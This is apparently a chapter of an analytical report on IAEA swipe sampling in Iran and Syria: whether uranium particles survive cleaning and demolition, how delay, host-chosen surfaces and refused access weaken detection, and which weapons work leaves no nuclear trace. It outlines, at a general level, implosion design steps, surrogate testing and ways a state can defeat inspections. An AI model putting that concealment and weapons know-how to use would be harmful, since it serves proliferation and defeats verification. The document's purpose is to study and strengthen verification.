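The swipes still carried particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium (20 percent U-235 or more), which matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory. The IAEA presented the results to Iran on 16 September, according to its November 2003 report under the same title. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted testing centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. The tests, carried out between 1999 and 2002, used 1.9 kilograms of imported gas, which Iran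 had earlier said might have leaked through faulty valves. Iran said the highest enrichment it had reached was 1.2 percent.

The particles remained after five months of delay and a renovation. The secret tests reached only 1.2 percent enrichment and could not have produced highly enriched uranium, so the particles did not show that the swipes had detected those tests. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad.

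The IAEA took swipe samples at the pilot enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz before any nuclear material was introduced there. On 11 June 2003 it told Iran that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran did not put uranium gas into the plant's first centrifuge until 25 June, so enrichment there could not have produced the particles. They must have come from outside the plant.

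To test Iran's explanation of where the highly enriched particles came from, the IAEA needed samples from the centrifuge parts and from their source. In early October 2003 Iranian officials said that all the Kalaye centrifuges had been scrapped, but they were in storage elsewhere in Tehran. Inspectors examined and sampled them at Natanz on 30 and 31 October. In 2005 the IAEA compared the particles from Iran with samples from centrifuge components that Pakistan had supplied. On balance, the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

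Most of the particles that alarmed inspectors had therefore probably come from another country's enrichment programme. They helped expose the Kalaye tests by showing that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but Iran was also under other pressure. The IAEA's centrifuge experts had already judged that Iran could not have developed the technology they saw at Natanz without testing it with uranium gas, and its Board of Governors had given Iran until the end of October to correct its failures. Kalaye is good evidence that particles can survive a renovation, but weaker evidence that swipes alone can reveal what people did in a building.

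The IAEA had met the same problem with depleted uranium at Tehran's research reactor and a nearby isotope plant. Iran suggested that some of it had come from shielded containers shipped from other countries. The IAEA compared the particles with samples taken in those countries and concluded that the containers could have been the source. If particles stay on a container during international shipment, a swipe can pick up traces of activity thousands of kilometres away.

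### Lavisan-Shian: a razed site

Iran went much further at Lavisan-Shian, a defence ministry site in Tehran, where it demolished every building between December 2003 and March 2004. Iran said it had cleared the site to return it to the city after a dispute, and supplied supporting documents. Delegates at the IAEA's June 2004 Board meeting mentioned allegations of nuclear work there. The IAEA (2004) asked for access on 22 June and its inspectors arrived promptly, six days later, but very little was left on the site.

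Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the site was cleared so thoroughly that no environmental sampling was possible. According to the IAEA's own November 2004 report, however, inspectors collected soil and vegetation samples, and laboratories found no evidence of nuclear material in them. The IAEA cautioned that the razing would make such material very difficult to detect in soil, so the negative result was only weak evidence that none had been there. Albright and colleagues add that Iran refused access to the rubble, which might have been more informative than the ground it came from.

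The IAEA later concluded that an institute at Lavisan-Shian had about 10 kilograms of undeclared natural uranium metal in 2002 and 2003, and that people there drilled and processed some of it at least twice in 2003 (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The IAEA relied mainly on information it had obtained that included detailed analyses of the metal, and it compared these analyses with results that Iran had supplied from another laboratory. It also used photographs and videos. Iran has denied that the site held any nuclear material it should have declared.

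If the IAEA is right, the June 2004 samples missed nuclear work that had taken place about a year earlier. This would not be surprising, because the quantity was small, the metal was natural uranium, and inspectors had only soil and plants to sample. When the IAEA asked to visit three other Iranian locations in 2019 and 2020, it decided that a new visit to Lavisan-Shian would have "no verification value" (IAEA, 2025). By then the site had long been a public park.

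Equipment removed before a demolition can still carry particles. In 2004 inspectors took swipe samples from a whole-body counter (a machine that measures radioactivity inside a person) that had once been at Lavisan-Shian. They also sampled a second counter from Esfahan and a trailer said to have housed one of the two, but Iran had yet to produce the other trailer. Lewis (2012) reports in *Say “Landscape Architect” in Farsi* that the IAEA later found enriched uranium particles on vacuum equipment once stored at the site. Iran blamed the supplier for the contamination. As with the centrifuge parts at Kalaye, the particles showed that the equipment had been in contact with enriched uranium, but not that this happened at Lavisan-Shian.

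Leftover material can also outlast the laboratory that made it. In 2003 the IAEA analysed a uranium compound at one Iranian laboratory and found depleted uranium that was not in the declared inventory. Iran then admitted to undeclared experiments at another laboratory, which it said no longer existed. Inspectors could not take swipes there, but they did not need them. However, they had access to the leftover material because Iran had declared related work, and a state hiding an entire programme is unlikely to give them such access.

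### Clearance and access dates at Iranian sites

Iran demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in the same months that it cleared Lavisan-Shian. Inspectors reached Varamin about 16 years later and still found particles. The table combines the IAEA's 2025 list of clearance and access dates with the sampling results.

| Location | What Iran removed | When | When inspectors arrived | Uranium particles found? |
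|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | All buildings; further sanitization | December 2003 to March 2004 | 28 June 2004 | No |
| Varamin | Most buildings; scraped the ground | January to May 2004 | 28 September 2020 | Yes: processed natural uranium |
| Turquzabad | Containers; further sanitization | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | Yes: processed natural uranium and some low-enriched uranium |
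| Marivan, support area | Most of the main buildings | July to December 2019 | 27 August 2020 | Yes: depleted uranium |
| Marivan, explosives test area | Control bunker | December 2020 to January 2021 | 27 August 2020, without access to the bunker | None reported |

The length of the delay does not explain these results, since inspectors found nothing at Lavisan-Shian three months after the clearance but found particles at Varamin after 16 years. The results would make sense if particles remain until somebody removes them, and if detection depends mainly on how much of the contaminated material Iran took away. The other differences between the sites all made particles easier to find at Varamin. Iran left some buildings standing there but demolished everything at Lavisan-Shian.

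Varamin had probably also been far more contaminated than Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA assesses that it was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore and converted it to uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003, possibly with some laboratory work on the fluorine compounds used to make enrichment gas. When Iran closed the plant, staff sorted its contents into 13 shipping containers. The IAEA says the equipment they removed included small, heavily contaminated cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, which may have been full. Drilling a few pieces of metal at Lavisan-Shian would have left much less contamination. Inspectors also had better laboratories in 2020 than in 2004. With only two sites and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

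If the particles found at Varamin date from before the demolition, they are evidence that traces can survive it. Iran has suggested that saboteurs planted them, in which case they might have been on the ground for a much shorter time. The IAEA found this claim unsubstantiated and has other evidence of uranium work at the site, so the particles more likely survived for 16 years.

Turquzabad is evidence of whether traces survive scraping rather than the passage of time. Satellite images showed workers scraping and landscaping the ground from early November 2018, and inspectors arrived in the month that this work ended. They found contamination so heavy and widespread that the IAEA concluded nuclear material itself had been there. Removing containers and reworking the ground for months had not cleaned the site. The Marivan bunker, in the last row of the table, provides no evidence about whether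 traces survive demolition, because Iran demolished it only after the inspectors had left.

### Dair Alzour: from a few particles to an excavation

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in 2007, and Syria then cleared the remains. Inspectors took samples there in June 2008, and the IAEA (2010) reported that the samples contained particles of processed natural uranium of a type not in Syria's declared inventory. Syria said the uranium came from the missiles that destroyed the building, but the IAEA considered this unlikely. Weapons that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, a cheap by-product of enrichment, rather than natural uranium.

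The particles had survived an airstrike and the levelling of the site, or else the demolition itself had spread them. They did not establish what the building was, and the IAEA said only that they pointed to possible nuclear activities and raised further questions. If the building was an unfinished reactor, as intelligence agencies believed, it might have held little or no fuel when it was bombed. Inspectors could then expect to find few particles, however well those particles survived.

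Inspectors did not sample the locations suspected of supporting the reactor until late June 2024, when Syria let them visit two of the three, according to the IAEA (2024), which said Syria had promised access to the third by November. Samples from one of the three contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate to uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel, according to Arms Control Today (2025). If this work served the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, the particles had lasted at least 17 years. The authorities who had since replaced the Assad government told the IAEA that they had no information that explained the particles, SpaceWar reported.

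Excavation produced much stronger evidence in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report on visits that August. Digging at the bombed site had uncovered cooling infrastructure, which the IAEA confirmed was consistent with a nuclear reactor. The IAEA concluded that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel storage site.

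The report also gave the purposes of the three related locations. One was for uranium conversion, fuel fabrication, or both, and is presumably where inspectors had found the particles. The other two stored construction material, and Syria planned to use one of them for reprocessing. If neither of these two ever held uranium, clean samples from them would be correct results rather than missed detections.

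In July 2026, 18 years after the IAEA first found particles at Dair Alzour, Syria told it in a letter about another site, where inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods. Particles can last for decades and still not lead inspectors to a place they don't know about. The 2008 swipes gave the IAEA a well-founded suspicion, but confirming what Syria had been building took a change of government and an excavation.

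### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

Successful removals rarely enter the record, because swipes from a site where a state removed every trace look the same as swipes from a place where nothing happened. When inspectors do find particles after a demolition, the IAEA reports the result and the case becomes well known.

In a hypothetical set of 40 sites with undeclared nuclear work, the owners only clean 20 and raze the other 20. If inspectors find particles at 18 of the cleaned sites and 2 of the razed ones, the public record will contain 20 discoveries. It may contain no confirmed failures, even though sampling missed half of all the sites and 90 percent of the razed ones. The true detection rate is even lower if there are other sites that inspectors never hear about.

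Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran, shows how little can be concluded from a clean result. After public reports of enrichment work there, inspectors visited three locations in October 2003. They saw nothing they could link directly to enrichment, and the samples showed no sign of nuclear material. The simplest explanation is that the reports were wrong, but the result cannot be used to estimate how often sampling works because nobody has independently established whether there was anything to find.

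Lavisan-Shian is a useful case because evidence from elsewhere later showed that sampling there had probably missed something. The four Iranian locations are also less biased than a list of famous successes, because the IAEA became interested in them for reasons other than particles. Sampling found uranium at three of the four. Even if they were a random sample of secret sites, three out of four would be compatible with true detection rates from 19 to 99 percent (95 percent confidence interval). They are not a random sample, because the IAEA knew about them only through documents, photographs or public allegations. A state that leaves no such evidence may also be more careful not to leave particles.

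To measure a detection rate, inspectors would need sites whose history is known independently of the swipes. They could sample declared nuclear buildings that their owners have since cleaned, gutted or demolished, and mix in samples from buildings that never held nuclear material. The laboratories would not know which samples were which. If the results were separated by whether a building was cleaned or razed, and by whether the plant handled grams or tonnes, inspectors could judge how much weight to give a negative swipe in each case. The trial would still miss any measures that governments take only when they have something to hide. Evidence from former secret programmes could help to fill that gap where a new government opens the files, as Syria's has begun to do.

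## How delay and limits on where inspectors sample weaken the result

Particles that survive in a building help inspectors only if somebody wipes the surfaces that hold them. Access for this work can be limited in four ways. Inspectors may arrive late, have too little time, be kept out of some places, or have to rely on samples taken by the host's staff. Sampling makes up for a short stay very well. It makes up for a late arrival if nobody has used the time to remove material, and for a closed room only if particles have escaped from it. It cannot settle doubts about who took a sample and where, because the result is only useful if the sample's origin is known.

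### Four kinds of limited access

A short stay weakens the result less than delay or limits on where inspectors can sample. Wiping a surface is quick, and the slow work happens later in the laboratory, so an inspector with two hours in a building can leave with nearly as many useful swipes as one with two days. With more time, inspectors can find out where the ventilation ducts lead, ask staff to move a cabinet, or go back to a wall that looks freshly painted. But either way they will leave before the results are ready, so a right to return is more useful than a few extra hours on the first visit.

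Delay does harm mainly because it gives the host time to remove evidence. The particles at Varamin probably lasted 16 years, so inspectors lose little if a building stands locked for a year, but a demolition crew can remove most of the evidence in a few weeks. Inspectors often cannot tell which has happened unless satellite images cover the period. The host can also take away equipment, including the surfaces that were closest to the work.

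When the host closes a room, inspectors depend on particles that have drifted or been tracked out of it. A corridor swipe may catch some, but a clean one is weak evidence about the room. Video is also a limited substitute for access, because inspectors cannot take swipes from it. In 2015 the IAEA wanted to see three workshops mentioned in documents about fitting a new payload to an Iranian missile. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran first showed inspectors a short video of each one. Iran had filmed the third only from outside, saying that the workshop had gone out of business. The videos, and a later visit to the two workshops still operating, were enough to confirm that these were the workshops in the documents.

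If the host's staff take the samples, inspectors need to be sure that the cloth touched the right surface with enough pressure and that nobody swapped it afterwards. A laboratory can't tell from a swipe who held it or which wall it touched, and extra swipes don't help if the same people take them in the same way. Inspectors therefore have to supply the cloths, watch the sampling and seal the bags.

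### How many swipes are enough

Suppose that a share *p* of the surfaces in a building hold enough particles for a swipe to pick up and a laboratory to find. A swipe of a surface chosen at random then misses with probability 1 − *p*. If inspectors take *n* swipes and the results are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds something is therefore

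1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for several values of *p*, and the number of swipes needed to reach 95 percent.

| Share of surfaces with detectable particles | 6 swipes | 10 swipes | 24 swipes | Swipes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 97% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 47% | 65% | 92% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 40% | 71% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 10% | 21% | 299 |

When the share of contaminated surfaces, *p*, is small, inspectors need roughly 3 divided by *p* swipes. If cleaning cuts that share from 30 to 5 percent, they need 59 swipes instead of 9 for the same confidence. A team that takes only ten swipes will probably find no contamination.

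Tariq Rauf's *Environmental Sampling in Iran* is a useful source for realistic values of *n*. Rauf, who worked on verification policy at the IAEA before he moved to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes kits of six swipes and says that inspectors fill three, four or more bags at each location. That makes 18 to 24 swipes or more, which is plenty for a room where a third of the surfaces are contaminated but too few for one that somebody has scrubbed well.

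Inspectors do not know *p* in advance, so they cannot calculate how many swipes they need, but they can estimate a limit on *p* from the results. If all 24 swipes are clean, a contaminated share above about 12 percent is unlikely, because it would have produced at least one hit more than 95 percent of the time. A smaller share remains quite possible, and one contaminated crack in the floor would be as conclusive as a contaminated building.

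The calculation also overstates the value of swipes taken close together. If someone has painted over a wall, all ten swipes from it will probably be clean for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

Rauf writes that the IAEA accepts a positive or negative result only if the findings of all three or four laboratories match. Taken literally, this rule would make light contamination almost impossible to confirm. Suppose that 5 percent of surfaces hold particles and three laboratories each receive six swipes. The chance that at least one laboratory finds particles is 60 percent, but the chance that all three do is only 2 percent.

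### Choosing the surfaces

Good inspectors choose the surfaces most likely to still hold particles, and this is their main advantage over a host who has cleaned. Imagine a building with 1,000 surfaces that a swipe could cover. Cleaners have removed the particles from all the open walls and floors, but half of the 100 awkward places, such as duct interiors, cable trays and floor joints, still hold some, so 5 percent of all the surfaces are contaminated. Five random swipes have a 23 percent chance of finding particles, compared with 97 percent for five swipes in the awkward places. An inspector who knows where dust collects, and is allowed to sample there, can therefore have a better chance with five swipes than one who takes fifty at random.

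Iran, or any other host, knows which rooms its staff used and which walls they have replaced. If it chooses the sampling spots and offers only surfaces it knows to be clean, each swipe has zero chance of finding contamination, and the formula gives zero for any number of swipes. This holds whatever share of the building's surfaces is contaminated.

Inspectors usually only suspect that a host is steering them away from all contaminated surfaces. If they put the chance of this at 30 percent, their chance of finding particles cannot exceed 70 percent, however many swipes they take. With 5 percent of surfaces contaminated, 59 swipes would give a 67 percent chance of finding particles, instead of the 95 percent expected without steering. A thousand more swipes would add about three percentage points. One swipe from a place the inspectors choose themselves, without warning the host, could add more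 than those thousand.

Limits on where inspectors can sample weaken a positive result much less than a clean one. A host has no reason to lead inspectors to incriminating particles, so uranium on a swipe from a spot the host picked is, if anything, more striking. The finding may still have an innocent explanation, but the host cannot blame the inspectors' choice of surface. A restricted visit can therefore be worth making even when a clean result would mean very little.

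### Parchin, 2005 to 2015

All four restrictions applied at Parchin, a military complex outside Tehran. IAEA inspectors first went there in January 2005. Iran let them choose one of four areas that interested them, and they selected five buildings there. In November 2005 they visited buildings elsewhere in the complex. The IAEA told its Board that inspectors had seen nothing unusual in the buildings they entered and that the environmental samples gave no indication of nuclear material there.

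These results were probably correct but irrelevant to the question that came up later. In its November 2011 report on Iran, the IAEA explained that the areas it had picked from satellite images in 2005 did not include the building it now suspected, so inspectors took no swipes there that year. Iran had limited the visits, but the inspectors' own lack of information did at least as much harm. Had they known to visit the building, they would have arrived less than two years after its last suspected use and long before it was altered.

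The suspicion concerned a large steel cylinder. According to the IAEA, information from member states indicated that Iran had installed it at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The information also suggested that Iran used the building until late 2003. The cylinder matched the published design of a chamber for containing the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Weapon designers could use such a chamber for hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosives compress a model of a bomb's core while fast instruments record how evenly it collapses. Such tests can use a heavy metal other than uranium, in which case even a perfect set of swipes might contain no uranium.

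The IAEA asked for access in February 2012 and got it in September 2015, three years and seven months later. Commercial satellite images taken in between appeared to show workers covering the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof. A large amount of liquid ran out of the building. Workers also demolished five other structures there and scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

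Iran may also have cleaned the building much earlier. The IAEA had information that when the country's organised weapons effort stopped in late 2003, staff cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would remain to identify the work. The alterations after 2012 may therefore have been a second clean-up. Nobody can separate the effects of any earlier cleaning from those of the later alterations, or say how much inspectors would have found if Iran had let them in straight away.

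Iranian technicians, not IAEA inspectors, took the swipe samples in September 2015. Iran's atomic energy organisation said no inspectors were present during the sampling, and the IAEA said it had monitored the work. In its final assessment, the IAEA said it had ensured that the samples came from the location of interest and had kept the chain of custody intact through its usual practices. The Director General and his head of safeguards entered the main building on 20 September, the day the agreed activities there ended.

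Rauf's article, apparently written before the sampling, makes the best technical case for having Iranians hold the sampling cloths. He thought this unusual but acceptable if IAEA inspectors watched directly, filmed the work, provided the kits and sealed the bags. One sealed bag could stay at the IAEA's office in Iran as a control in case of a dispute. He also thought Iran had a fair reason to insist on its own technicians, because inspectors' clothing can carry particles from an earlier inspection in another country.

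Rauf's safeguards protect well against a swapped cloth or a contaminated glove, but less well against a technician who wipes too lightly. They also depend on inspectors choosing the surfaces. The IAEA's assessment doesn't give the number of swipes or list the spots. If the IAEA picked every spot and watched each one by camera, it lost little by leaving the wiping to Iranians. The alterations to the building were a far greater handicap, because no procedure on the day could recover evidence from a wall that Iran had already replaced.

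### What the samples contained

The Director General found no chamber or associated equipment in the building. He and his deputy saw recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. The missing ventilation parts may have mattered a good deal, because ducts are among the best places to look for old dust, although the inside of the chamber would have been even better.

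Iran said that the building had always been a store for chemicals used to make explosives. The IAEA tested the samples for uranium and also for explosive compounds and the chemicals used to make them, but it detected no such compounds or chemicals that would have pointed to long-term storage. It also obtained new satellite images after Iran disputed the earlier ones with its own aerial photograph. The new images supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at the location in the summer of 2000. The IAEA concluded that the samples and images together did "not support" Iran's account.

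The failure to find explosives in the samples is weaker evidence against Iran's account than it may seem. If the building works removed uranium, they could also have removed chemical residues. A state that cleans a building to hide one activity can also destroy evidence for its innocent explanation of the place. The images of a cylinder are therefore stronger evidence against Iran's account than the chemical results are.

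According to a footnote, laboratories identified two particles that appeared to be natural uranium that people had chemically modified. The IAEA judged that so few particles of this composition and shape were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material". It did not say that the building was clean, or that Iran had used uranium there. It concluded more firmly that Iran's activities since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" effective verification.

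The footnote's wording is sensible for natural uranium, which analysts can recognise as processed only by the chemistry and shape of its particles. A single particle of highly enriched uranium would have been much harder to explain as background dust.

### The dispute over the two particles

Some US officials, however, were working on the assumption that the particles came from Iran's past weapons work, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2016. Their assumption is plausible because Iran had not declared any nuclear material at Parchin, its explanation of the building did not involve uranium, and it had thoroughly refurbished the building while the IAEA waited for access. There could have been several thousand particles before the refurbishment, of which only two remained.

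The IAEA also has good reason to be cautious. Iran has mined, converted and enriched uranium on a large scale, and people or equipment could have carried a few particles from one of its nuclear plants to a military site. The refurbishment brought workers, tools and building materials into the room. A wall built in 2013 cannot have collected dust directly from an experiment in 2003, though older dust could have settled on it later.

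The better reading depends largely on how many such particles inspectors would find in a comparable Iranian building with no nuclear history. To use invented numbers, suppose past uranium work would have left an average of two particles on the swipes after all the cleaning. If ordinary contamination would produce an average of 0.2, finding exactly two is about 17 times as likely with uranium work as without it. If ordinary contamination would produce an average of one, the same finding is only about 1.5 times as likely, which makes it very weak evidence of uranium work. The IAEA's assessment gives no background rate to use in place of these invented ones.

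Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security, which David Albright heads, both argued that the IAEA needed to take more samples. The statistics support them. Finding two particles in a set of swipes is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 particles per set (95 percent confidence interval). If the true average was two, a second set of the same size would have had an 86 percent chance of finding at least one more particle.

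The location of further particles would also have helped show whether they came from uranium work in the building or from visitors' shoes. Uranium work should leave more particles near the chamber's old position, in the floor joints and in the drains than at the entrance or in a similar building across the complex, whereas visitors' shoes should not. Inspectors could have wiped a few such buildings for comparison. Even a clean second set of samples would have helped, by making the accidental explanation more likely.

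The timetable left barely any time to request a second round of sampling. In July 2015, Iran and the IAEA agreed to try to resolve all outstanding questions by the end of the year. The samples left Parchin in late September, laboratories needed weeks to analyse them, and the Director General issued his assessment on 2 December. The Board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December. Even with more time, the IAEA would still have needed permission to return.

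Like Vogt, Rauf doubted that a state could be confident of erasing all signs of nuclear material. If he is right, the two particles found at Parchin after years of building work might be what inspectors should expect, and the method worked. But those particles were too few for the IAEA to draw a conclusion from them, so a state may not need to erase every sign.

### No access: the Iranian sites since June 2025

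With no access, *n* is zero and so is the chance of finding anything. This is the case at the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The affected sites included seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026). Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities since the attacks.

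Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station in June 2026 and again in September and October. The latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, records that the IAEA kept giving notice of inspections elsewhere in Iran and that Iran allowed none of them. Iran refused access even to the Tehran research reactor and a multipurpose laboratory, which the strikes of June 2025 had not damaged.

Iran gives security as its reason, telling the IAEA in a letter of 3 November that continuing American threats to attack its nuclear facilities had removed the conditions for normal safeguards. At the end of the month its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). At the November Board meeting, the United States,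 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA's Director General has proposed a more gradual return to inspections. He called for "incremental steps", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and has suggested revisiting an agreement on inspection procedures that Iran signed in September 2025 and cancelled two months later.

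If inspectors do return, they will be able to answer only some of their questions with swipes. The most urgent question is how much highly enriched uranium Iran still has, which swipes can't measure. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms of this. Some of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. Swipes inside the tunnels might well pick up particles enriched to 60 percent, whether the containers were still there or had been removed. To account for the stock, inspectors need to find the containers, weigh them and measure what is inside.

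The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The IAEA lacks the information to rule out diversion, but its statement is not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium into a weapons programme.

Swipes could be more useful at the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Swipes from a plant that had never operated should in principle carry no enriched uranium. But diplomats have said they believe the plant is inside the same tunnel network, where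 staff, vehicles or bomb damage could have spread particles from the stored uranium. A positive swipe would then not show that anyone had enriched uranium at the plant.

Uranium particles enriched to 60 percent would be much stronger evidence if they were found at a place with no declared connection to the stock. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the IAEA knows to have produced and accumulated such material, so inspectors would have an obvious source to consider. But a well-sealed container might leave no particles behind, and inspectors would first need a reason to suspect the place and then permission to enter it. Iran has allowed no complementary access since February 2021, so even with a good tip about a warehouse or tunnel, inspectors could not currently get in to take samples.

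## Weapons work that leaves no nuclear trace

A state can do much of the work on a nuclear weapon without any uranium or plutonium. Swipe samples cannot detect this work, even if inspectors arrive the next day and wipe every surface in the building. In 2015 the IAEA assessed twelve areas of suspected weapons work in Iran, and only one of them necessarily involved uranium. For the others, the agency relied mainly on documents, satellite images, interviews and information from other governments.

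### Steps that need no uranium or plutonium

Most modern fission weapons use implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium until a chain reaction starts. *High-Explosives Testing in Nuclear Weapons Programmes* (Bergner and Laderman, 2026) describes how detonators set off a booster charge, which sets off the main charge surrounding the core. The pressure wave has to squeeze the core evenly and at exactly the right time.

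Engineers can develop detonators and fire them in groups to check that they go off together. They may use explosive lenses to merge the separate explosions into one inward wave. These lenses combine fast and slow explosives in shapes that bend the wave as a glass lens bends light. Or they may use multipoint initiation, which spreads the detonation to many points on the surface of the main charge. Engineers can test either system without a nuclear core, and designers can model all this on a computer.

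To study the core itself, laboratories run hydrodynamic tests like those suspected at Parchin. The name comes from the way metal briefly flows like a liquid under such pressure. Laboratories replace the core with an inert surrogate and compare the implosion with the computer's prediction. Some go on to subcritical tests, which use real uranium or plutonium in amounts too small for a sustained chain reaction. Bergner and Laderman report that each subcritical experiment costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to five years to plan, so laboratories prepare for it with cheaper tests on surrogates.

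Missile engineers can work with dummies too. They need to know whether a payload will fit in the nose cone and survive launch and re-entry, and they can test this with a dummy of the right size and weight.

Centrifuge parts stay free of uranium until someone feeds uranium gas into the centrifuge. The highly enriched particles found at Natanz in 2003 had reached Iran on second-hand parts, so inspectors sampling a workshop that made new parts might have found nothing. In August 2014 Iran gave the IAEA managed access to its centrifuge assembly and rotor production workshops, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. In such workshops, inspectors can learn more by counting rotors than by taking swipe samples.

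However, no state can build a bomb without nuclear material. It has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, then turn it into metal and shape it, and all of this can leave particles. For most states, obtaining the material is the hardest part, so swipes are useful at the stage where a secret programme is most likely to stall. They are much less useful against a state that already has the material. If Iran still has its stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, swipes cannot detect much of the remaining work on a weapon.

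### Surrogates and contamination

The IAEA's 2015 assessment describes three cases in which Iran reportedly used surrogate materials. The first was early work on producing uranium salts, in which Iran used surrogates "to avoid the possibility of uncontrolled contamination", according to information the IAEA had received. The second was preparatory work on turning a uranium fluoride compound into metal, with lead oxide used in place of the uranium compound. The third was a four-year programme, starting around 2006, to validate a neutron source (a device that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction). Information from a member state indicated that Iran also used non-nuclear material in this programme to avoid contamination. Iran denied working on neutron sources of this type.

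A state might avoid contamination to protect staff and equipment or to leave nothing for inspectors to find. The assessment doesn't establish which motive Iran had. Nuclear-armed states use surrogates openly, so using them is not by itself a sign of concealment. But if a state does have something to hide, this ordinary laboratory practice also conceals it without extra effort.

Bergner and Laderman note that uranium and plutonium behave differently from inert surrogates, which is why the United States still pays for subcritical tests. A new nuclear state might want the same reassurance and leave traces by testing with nuclear material, but it could also rely on surrogates and accept more uncertainty about how its weapon would perform.

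### The twelve areas of the 2015 assessment

The table uses the assessment's numbering, E.1 to E.12. The middle column is an inference from what each kind of work requires, since the IAEA did not sort the areas this way. The last column gives the main evidence the IAEA described.

| Area | Could a uranium swipe have found it? | What the IAEA relied on |
|---|---|---|
| E.1 Programme management | No | Information on organisations and their leaders, much of which Iran confirmed in 2015 |
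| E.2 Procurement | No | Signs of purchases and attempted purchases; Iran's admission that it had enquired about a high-speed camera |
| E.3 Acquiring nuclear material | Yes, except for trials with surrogates | Documents; managed access to the Gchine uranium mine; material accounts from an Iranian laboratory |
| E.4 Nuclear components for a bomb | Only if uranium was used | A 15-page document on making uranium metal and shaping it into hemispheres; information on work with surrogates |
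| E.5 Detonators | No | Information on tests in 2002–2003; Iran's own video, test results and explanations |
| E.6 Setting off the explosives | No | Information from member states; a foreign expert's publications; devices that Iran showed inspectors |
| E.7 Hydrodynamic experiments | Only if uranium was used | Satellite images and other information on a steel cylinder at Parchin, where swipes yielded only two relevant particles |
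| E.8 Computer modelling | No | Information from member states; Iranian publications and a doctoral thesis |
| E.9 Neutron source | Only if uranium was used | Information from member states; a visit to an Iranian institution doing neutron research |
| E.10 Preparing a nuclear test | No | Information on firing detonators over a long distance; a document on test safety |
| E.11 Fitting the payload to a missile | No | Project documents; videos of three workshops and visits to two |
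| E.12 Fuzing, arming and firing | No | Project documents |

Swipes could not have found anything in eight of the twelve areas, and in three more, whether they could depended on which material Iran chose. The remaining area, acquiring nuclear material, matters more than any other, so swipes cover more than a twelfth of the problem.

In 2015 the IAEA reported no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle in Iran beyond what Iran had by then admitted. Swipe samples taken at Varamin five years later helped to overturn that conclusion, but the fuel cycle was the one area where sampling was sure to be relevant. Future swipes cannot overturn the agency's conclusions about the detonators or the computer models, because that work leaves no nuclear trace.

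Without particles to analyse, the IAEA checked Iran's explanations against dates and records. Iran said, for example, that it had developed a fast-acting type of detonator to prevent accidents with explosives. In May 2014 it listed five such accidents, but the IAEA found that they did not fit the timing and were unrelated to the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more. These had happened at the right time, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. For the modelling work, IAEA analysts compared Iranian publications with the studies that member states had described, and found matching text and similar parameters.

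This kind of checking can expose a poor explanation, but it seldom proves the alternative. The IAEA concluded that the detonators had characteristics relevant to a nuclear weapon, but acknowledged that their civilian and conventional military use was growing. Such checking is also slow and depends on what others choose to supply. The IAEA had received no additional information on procurement, test preparations or the firing system since its 2011 report.

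### Marivan

Marivan was an outdoor explosives range in the mountains of central Iran, about 24 kilometres north of the town of Abadeh, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Abadeh is Marivan*. In 2011 the IAEA reported a large explosive experiment "in the region of" Marivan, which it corrected in 2015 to a location *called* Marivan. The mistake probably arose because there is also a town called Marivan in western Iran, hundreds of kilometres away. Swipe samples taken near that town would have been clean, but they would have provided no evidence about the range.

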